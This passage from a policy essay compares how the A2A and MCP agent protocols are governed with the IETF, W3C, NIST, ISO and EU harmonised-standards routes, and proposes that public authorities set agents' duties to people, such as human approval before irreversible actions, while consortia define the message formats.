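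Two months later, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A. Developers no longer had to choose between the two rivals, and A2A became more useful to everyone who had already adopted it. But developers who disliked A2A's rules lost one of their few alternatives. Ten months after the merger, Kang and Diponegoro scored IBM's protocol separately and gave it a point for deliberation because it let agents make, reject and counter proposals. If they read it correctly, A2A supports negotiation less well than the protocol it absorbed.

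In August 2026, A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio into the Agentic AI Foundation, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*. This third move changed less than the earlier ones because Google had already given up sole control more than a year before.

A2A and MCP both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, but they are governed quite differently, unless A2A's steering committee has changed its rules since the spring. The foundation nevertheless claims in its announcement that its projects, from AGENTS.md to A2A, are now "governed in the same way and in the same place".

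### Eight seats, one per company

The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, as it stood in March 2026, makes a Technical Steering Committee responsible for all technical oversight. The committee's eight seats belong to the seven founding organisations and IBM, which appears to have received its seat in exchange for agreeing to the merger. Each company appoints one employee and can replace that person at any time. Under the Model Context Protocol project's rules, by contrast, seats belong to individuals.

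| | A2A (March 2026 rules) | MCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds a seat | A company | An individual |
| Who fills it | The company | The lead maintainers |
| If the person changes employer | The company appoints a replacement | The person keeps the seat |
| Seats per company | One | No limit |
| Individual veto | None | Each of the two lead maintainers |
| End date for the arrangement | 18 months after the project began, unless the committee picks another date | None |

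Suppose an A2A committee member from a cloud company comes to believe that agents should have to ask a human before any destructive action. If the company fears that this would annoy its customers, it can send someone else to the next meeting. An MCP maintainer in the same position would keep the seat but might lose their job. A2A's rule makes company interests explicit, but it gives members less protection when their conscience conflicts with their employer's interests.

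In other ways A2A's rules are fairer than MCP's. Google has one vote in eight and can't block a change the others want, whereas either of MCP's lead maintainers can. The project aims for consensus, with votes as a last resort. When the committee votes at a meeting, half the members make a quorum and a majority of those present is normally enough, so three companies could in theory approve a decision, though an electronic vote needs five.

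The committee's meetings are meant to be open to the public, with recordings online. Important changes should be discussed on GitHub with "adequate notice and time for comment". In March the project had not yet specified how long that was.

The eight seats were supposed to be temporary. The rules call this arrangement the "startup phase" and provide for a "steady state" composition 18 months after the project's inception, which is December 2026 if counted from the donation in June 2025. The rules list elections or seats for the leaders of technical subprojects as options, but the current members choose the method and may also change the date. The eight companies therefore decide how much of their own power to give up, much as MCP's lead maintainers do, although A2A's rules at least set a default date for the decision. The foundation's announcement in August didn't mention the committee.

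Only Google, Microsoft and AWS hold both a seat on A2A's committee and one of the foundation's platinum memberships. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have great influence over MCP, have no vote on A2A's committee under the March rules. This makes it harder for any one company to steer both protocols. But all eight companies on the committee sell software or cloud services to businesses, and none is there to represent a hospital that runs agents or the traveller with the non-refundable ticket.

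### Large users without a vote

Adopting A2A counts for little towards a seat on its committee, as Huawei and Tencent show. Huawei's assistant Celia can use A2A to give an app's agent a long task, control the app's screens through it or get recommendations from it. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect in this way to assistants from Huawei and other Android phone makers, letting users have an assistant send messages and start voice or video calls.

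Few deployments of A2A are likely to involve as many private conversations, yet neither company had a seat on the steering committee in March. Huawei's gold membership of the foundation doesn't give it one, because the committee is a separate body. Both companies can contribute, attend meetings and comment, and their engineers can become maintainers if the committee votes them in. At least 254 of the 262 organisations that contribute to A2A have no seat of their own under these rules.

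Huawei and Tencent can still protect themselves fairly well. Huawei controls the assistant and the platform on which the app agents run, and Tencent can refuse to connect WeChat. In its announcement, the foundation describes the WeChat connection as running with "dual authorization" through A2A. It doesn't explain the term, which may mean that both the user and the app have to agree. The A2A specification doesn't require dual authorization, so the companies appear to have set a stricter rule than A2A's committee did.

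A small app developer has neither a vote on the committee nor that kind of bargaining power. A person who answers a WeChat call that an assistant placed has even less say, and A2A's core rules don't require the assistant to reveal that a machine started the call.

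## The alternatives: the IETF, NIST and formal standards bodies

People who answer calls from someone else's AI assistant have no say in A2A's rules, but they could join a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) immediately, without paying a fee or representing a company. Bucknall and colleagues use the IETF as their main point of comparison for AAIF. Government agencies and treaty organisations could also write rules for agents. All of these bodies have started work on agents, but very little of it concerns how agents should behave.

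### How the IETF decides

The IETF has no members, and people take part as individuals even when a company pays them. Working groups draft standards in public and decide by rough consensus. They often test for it by humming, which lets the chairs gauge each side's support without counting heads. The chairs decide when a group has reached consensus and make sure the objections have been addressed. Under the IETF's guidance, a group with 100 people in favour and five against may not have rough consensus if nobody has addressed the five people's objection.

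A finished draft goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which asks the whole IETF for comments before approving a standard. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a group of senior participants, settles disputes about the IESG's actions, according to *HTTP Cookies*, a history from 2001. MCP has no comparable way to appeal technical decisions, because nobody ranks above its two lead maintainers.

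The IETF draws ten people at random from volunteers who have taken part recently, for example by attending three of the last five meetings. These ten serve for a year as the Nominating Committee, which appoints leaders to the IESG, the IAB and the board of the IETF's administrative company, mostly for two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition against a leader, the IETF draws a recall committee in the same way, and a three-quarters majority of that committee can remove the leader.

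The lottery is a good defence against one company but a poor one against an industry whose members want the same thing. Suppose, for illustration, that one company employs 20% of the volunteers. The lottery alone would give it two of the ten seats on average and about a 0.6% chance of getting six or more, and the IETF also allows at most two committee members from the same employer. But if large technology companies together employed 60% of the volunteers, their employees would get at least six seats in about 63% of draws, ignoring the two-seat limit.

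### Who actually takes part

The IETF is less open in practice than in principle. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. That is three to four times an equal share, though everyone else still wrote more than half of the drafts. These figures also measure who does the writing, which isn't quite the same as who makes the decisions.

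Some companies pay people to work on IETF standards full time, and contributors from a handful of companies have proposed many of the key protocols. Critics call this corporate capture. *HTTP Cookies* explains that, by custom, other participants assume these people speak for themselves and not for their employers. The same assumption applies to MCP's maintainers, and it is equally hard to check in both cases.

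Bucknall and colleagues cite other critics' complaints that the IETF's confrontational working culture shuts out non-profit organisations. They also concede that the IETF is a technocratic, unrepresentative group of a few thousand people whose decisions affect billions.

The IETF's main advantage over MCP and AAIF is that its leaders are accountable. They serve fixed terms, and ordinary participants can remove them. But to qualify for the Nominating Committee through attendance, a person has to follow three week-long technical meetings, and the person who answered the assistant's call is very unlikely to do that.

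### A privacy rule that browser makers ignored

The history of cookies is a useful test of whether a more open body would produce better conduct rules. Cookies are small files that websites store in a user's browser. Netscape, a browser company, introduced them on its own in 1994, much as Anthropic introduced MCP, and the IETF later took up the work.

*The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies*, also from 2001, credits the IETF's public process with quickly spotting the privacy problems of third-party cookies, which let an advertiser follow a user from site to site. It argues that if cookies had started at the IETF, engineers could have found and fixed these flaws before the technology spread.

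The first half of that argument is convincing, since people outside Netscape did find the problem. The second half is more doubtful. The IETF's first cookie standard, published in 1997, required browsers to block most third-party cookies by default. An open process had produced this strict rule in the user's interest, but Netscape and Microsoft, which made the leading browsers, left the cookies on. By then many websites and advertisers relied on cookies as they were, so the companies might have followed an earlier rule. Still, better procedures at MCP would not by themselves make applications ask before they delete a file.

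### What the IETF has taken on

IETF participants considered human approval from the start. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a January blog post, followed a side meeting that drew 125 people in person and about as many online. The post, which stresses that its opinions are personal, gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant in Shenzhen and suggests that the user should confirm any payment. It also asks whether standardisation would itself cause prompt fatigue.

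In March, the IETF held a session to map the many efforts under way, including work at the Linux Foundation, according to notes by the Internet Society. At a July meeting in Vienna, engineers from companies such as Cisco, Huawei, Nokia and Alibaba made the main proposal, a working group called AGENTPROTO. It would design a layer beneath MCP and A2A to keep track of work that several agents share, so that a user could, for example, cancel a hotel booking and keep the flight.

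The draft charter put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope. According to the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), Altanai Bisht objected that the protocol could at least carry audit signals to help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls. Another participant asked whether the work would help establish who is legally liable for an agent, and said the American Bar Association was interested.

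The chairs then asked for a show of hands on eight questions, including these:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

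These polls are not binding, because the chairs still have to confirm consensus on the mailing list. Participants backed a working group by three to one and rejected its scope by a slightly larger margin. One of the organisers pointed out that a "no" on scope might only mean that the text was incomplete. The last two rows are more worrying for the proposal, because the IETF's motto is "rough consensus and running code" and many more people wanted to write the standard than to implement it.

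The IETF also has no authority over the protocols that developers already use. The chairs told the meeting the new group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but "cannot direct" them. Santosh Pallagatti asked why those communities, which already manage shared context at scale, would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer. Five days later, MCP's maintainers published the version that removed protocol-level sessions, so the proposed layer would have to fit a protocol that had just moved in the opposite direction. Relations still seem friendly. Someone from MCP had proposed an edit to the charter, and the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, the request for the session, says coordination is expected to happen through people who take part in both places.

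A narrower group, Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN), has moved faster. It will specify how software finds an agent and learns how to contact it. According to the IETF's notes from the July meeting, Éric Vyncke, the IETF official responsible, thought the group could be ready in November. The IETF had approved the group's charter by 22 October.

The protocol itself will take longer. Under the draft timetable in the IETF's *WG Review* (2026), the group would submit it in December 2027, 17 months after the Vienna meeting. By comparison, MCP's maintainers published their first version and four revisions within 20 months. A2A's agent cards already cover part of DAWN's scope. The charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), excludes all communication after the initial discovery and any method of evaluating whether an agent deserves trust. It lists AGENTPROTO among the working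 groups with which DAWN will coordinate, which suggests that AGENTPROTO has formed or soon will.

The proposal closest to a conduct rule, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, has faced the most difficulty. Kühlewind (2026) argues in it that existing logs can't connect what a user wanted with what agents at several companies then did. The proposal would define common records of who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed. Such records could show when a booking agent gave a traveller's passport details to a reseller, which A2A's task states don't reveal.

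On 6 July, two weeks before its Vienna meeting, the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session. It gave the subject a session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda set aside 30 minutes for open discussion and listed the end user's perspective as one of three use cases. If a working group follows, it would probably need at least another year to finish a standard, and MCP and A2A would still have to adopt it.

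Two older groups deal with automated visitors to websites. Web Bot Auth, which the IETF announced in October 2025 (*WG Action*, 2025), is working on a way for automated software to prove its identity to websites. The other group is working on a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content. Flanagan notes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026) that this group doesn't try to enforce these preferences or check whether anyone respects them. Its work would at least let people who never chose to use an AI system state their preferences, which MCP's consent rules don't do.

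### The web consortium

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has left agents mainly to its community groups. Anyone can join these groups without paying the W3C's membership fee, but their reports are not W3C standards. According to a W3C mailing list, the AI Agent Protocol group was meeting in late 2025. The draft charter of the Semantic Agent Communication Community Group covers delegation, records of what agents did and ways to describe a user's intent. These topics are more closely related to how agents behave than most of the IETF's work is, but the group is at an early stage.

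Moving this work into the consortium's formal groups could narrow who takes part. *Who shapes Web standards* (2025) measured how unevenly representatives in W3C groups were spread across organisations, using a Gini index that runs from 0 (equal numbers from each) towards 1 (nearly everyone from one organisation). The index was 0.68 in chartered groups, which write the standards, and 0.44 in the others. By resampling the data, the researchers estimated that chance alone would produce a figure as high as 0.68 only 1.1% of the time. Google had far more representatives than any other organisation. The researchers suspect that the membership fee selects for large organisations and those most interested in influencing standards.

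Each organisation has one vote in the W3C, so Google can't outvote others by sending more people, but it can follow more discussions at once and coordinate its position across them. The study didn't measure who edited the texts or chaired the groups, which may matter more.

### NIST's initiative

In the United States, the standards agency NIST is the obvious public candidate. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has run the AI Agent Standards Initiative since February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives three aims: that people adopt agents with confidence, that agents act securely on behalf of users, and that they work together smoothly. The programme's own page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, adds a fourth, "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

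The initiative's first pillar is to help industry lead. NIST convenes technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, but leaves companies to write the standards. Bucknall and colleagues list two products as of October: a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and a request for information about the security of AI agents. The government published the request on 8 January, before the initiative formally began.

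Anyone can respond to such a request, including a consumer group that could never afford a seat at AAIF. The process is weaker than notice-and-comment rulemaking, though, because NIST hasn't proposed a rule and doesn't have to explain why it rejected an objection. The subjects, identity and authorisation, also favour technical answers. They determine which agent may act for whom, but not whether a person ought to approve a particular deletion.

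Bucknall and colleagues think NIST is right to work with industry-led projects, since governments that ignore such projects risk writing standards nobody uses. They seem right about message formats. But a public body that helps industry lead does not offer an alternative to industry's authority. NIST is also a non-voting associate member of AAIF.

The aim of dominance also creates a problem for people outside the United States. An elected government may reasonably favour its own country's companies, but a nurse in Kenya whose hospital uses an American agent can't vote in US elections and has no reason to expect NIST to protect her interests when they conflict with an American vendor's.

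### The ITU, ISO and China

Bucknall and colleagues report that the ITU (a United Nations agency) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a government research institute) have started to develop standards specifically for AI agents. ISO has so far written none, but its joint committee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission does closely related work.

These bodies could represent the Kenyan nurse better, because Kenya belongs to both ISO and the ITU. But to use its membership, a country needs engineers with the time to attend and a government that cares about the subject. Even then, its delegate may know no more about the nurse's hospital than an engineer at Google does.

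These organisations don't divide neatly along national lines. Chinese companies were prominent among those that proposed AGENTPROTO, and several belong to AAIF. If each government still promoted its own agent standards, developers might have to support several incompatible formats. The extra work would fall on companies first, so they have a good reason to keep cooperating in shared bodies even when their governments compete.

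### What the defeat of OSI proves

Opponents of official standard-setting often cite TCP/IP's victory over OSI, the rival network standards from ISO and a committee of the ITU. They usually conclude that official bodies are too slow, but the history supports a narrower conclusion.

Public authorities backed both TCP/IP and OSI. The US Defense Department paid for the research behind TCP/IP, and every computer on its network, ARPANET, had to use TCP/IP from 1 January 1983, when the older protocol was permanently switched off. TCP/IP's early success therefore did not come from free choice in a market. Some private companies, including IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation, endorsed OSI, which lost to TCP/IP.

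The two camps differed more clearly in how they worked. The IETF expected a proposal to come with a working implementation, and its participants revised specifications as they learned from use. OSI's committees tried to complete specifications before anyone had built them, and their compromises were hard to implement.

Timing also favoured TCP/IP, which universities and research centres already relied on in the 1980s. ISO might have had a chance in 1983 if it had worked faster, but replacing TCP/IP became practically impossible after the web took off in 1993, and governments in the United States and Europe let their OSI mandates lapse.

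X.509, the format for the digital certificates that let a browser check a website's identity, came out of the OSI work and is still essential. Official bodies can evidently produce a lasting technical standard, at least when it does a limited job and fits into systems people already use.

OSI's failure is a strong argument against official replacements for MCP and A2A. An international committee that designed a full replacement for MCP today would repeat OSI's mistake, and AGENTPROTO could run into the same trouble. But the failure is a weak argument against official conduct rules, such as a rule about when a person must approve an agent's action. Such rules don't compete with a message format, and developers can follow them without abandoning a network.

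### When a government adopts a private specification

A government can also give legal force to a specification it did not write. It may do this through procurement, which binds only companies that want its business, or through legislation, which binds everyone in its jurisdiction. The US requirement that federal websites support HTTPS applied only to the government's own sites, but it helped make encryption normal across the web.

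Suppose a health ministry buys assistants for its hospitals and requires suppliers to follow the November 2025 version of MCP, including every recommendation marked SHOULD. MCP only recommends human approval of tool calls, but the contract makes it mandatory for these suppliers. The ministry can then withhold payment if an assistant deletes records without asking, even though MCP itself hasn't changed.

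Then the maintainers publish the July 2026 revision and deprecate sampling, along with the user's right to read and edit what a server sends to a model. If the contract specifies the November version, the hospitals formally keep that protection, but fewer and fewer outside servers will support it. If the contract specifies "the latest version", the core maintainers have changed the terms of a public contract without the ministry's approval.

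If a law requires developers to use a private standard, the standard can no longer be defended on the usual ground that they are free to decline it. A legislature that wrote "the latest version of MCP" into law would give part of its power to eight people who work for AAIF's platinum companies. It could avoid this by naming a dated version and reviewing each update, though this would slow security fixes. It could also copy the rules it wants into the statute and cite the protocol only for message formats.

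### Harmonised standards and the right to read them

The European Union's product safety laws have long set essential requirements in general terms, for example that a toy must not poison a child. The European Commission then asks a recognised standards organisation to write the technical details. Once the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. A product that complies is presumed to meet the legal requirement. Manufacturers may take another route, but they must then prove that their product is safe, so most follow the standard.

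For years the public usually had to pay to read these documents. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four of them, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, citing copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that an overriding public interest therefore required the Commission to disclose them. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

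People can't follow or object to a legal rule they can't read, and this reasoning fits agent protocols well. Anyone can read the MCP and A2A specifications for free, whereas ISO usually charges for its standards, so the vendor consortium gives the public better access than the official body does.

The case also shows how a court can help outsiders. The two organisations had no seat on the committees that wrote the standards. They needed only a legal right to information and judges who didn't depend on the Commission or the standards organisations. An outsider who thinks MCP's maintainers ignored users' interests can post a comment on GitHub, but no independent body has to hear a complaint. But litigation was slow for a field where protocols can change several times a year. The organisations made their request in 2018 and waited more than five years for the final ruling.

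### Public duties and private formats

The EU's method suggests how to divide the work for agents. Public authorities would decide what agents owe to people, and the consortia would decide how software carries out those duties. For actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a lease or giving up a non-refundable ticket, it might work like this:

1. A legislature requires companies that operate agents to prevent irreversible harm, or to show that an authorised person approved the action with the important facts in view.
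2. A regulator consults the public and settles hard cases, such as whether one approval can cover 40 deletions.
3. The maintainers of MCP and A2A design a message that records the approval and what the person saw.
4. Independent assessors test whether applications really show people what the record claims.
5. Someone who suffers harm can go to court and rely on the legal duty, even if they never used the agent.

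This arrangement addresses the complaint that officials lack expertise, because engineers still design the messages. It also gives third parties a remedy that neither protocol offers. Because the duty concerns the outcome, companies could often meet it without adding another prompt. For example, moving files to a recoverable folder for 30 days protects the lease better than showing a dialog that the user clicks away.

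Its weakness is that technical details can contain political decisions. If a law requires "meaningful" approval and the standard lets any click qualify, the drafters have decided how much protection people get. To limit this, EU law obliges standards organisations to encourage consumer groups and others to take part, and the EU helps fund some of these groups. But the final votes on European standards still belong mainly to national standards bodies. A regulator could keep more control by writing the sensitive definitions itself, as in step 2, but it would need staff who understand agents well enough to recognise which definitions are sensitive.

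Delay is a serious problem here too. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and relies on harmonised standards for the details, but the European standards organisations missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. MCP's maintainers, by contrast, issued recommendations on how servers may question users and made them requirements five months later. A consortium can evidently write a conduct rule quickly when it wants to, and a legal duty would give it a reason to do so. The AI Act also allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if suitable standards don't arrive, a fallback that would be useful for agents.

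Under this design, the United States, the EU and China could still pursue their national interests by imposing different duties, which is easier to manage than three incompatible message formats. A host can use the same protocol in two countries but ask for approval in only one, much as websites adapt to different privacy laws. People would have the least protection in countries whose governments have too little market power to make vendors comply.

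The division works least well where a private format limits what the law can achieve. A2A doesn't give a client any record of the outside parties with whom another company's agent shared data. A court could order the travel company to explain why a reseller received a customer's passport details, but the customer would first have to find out that it happened. Lawmakers could require every company that runs an agent to keep such a record and disclose it to the person concerned. The companies on A2A's committee would then have a commercial reason to agree on a common format for the record, and the IETF's work on auditing might by then be able to supply one.
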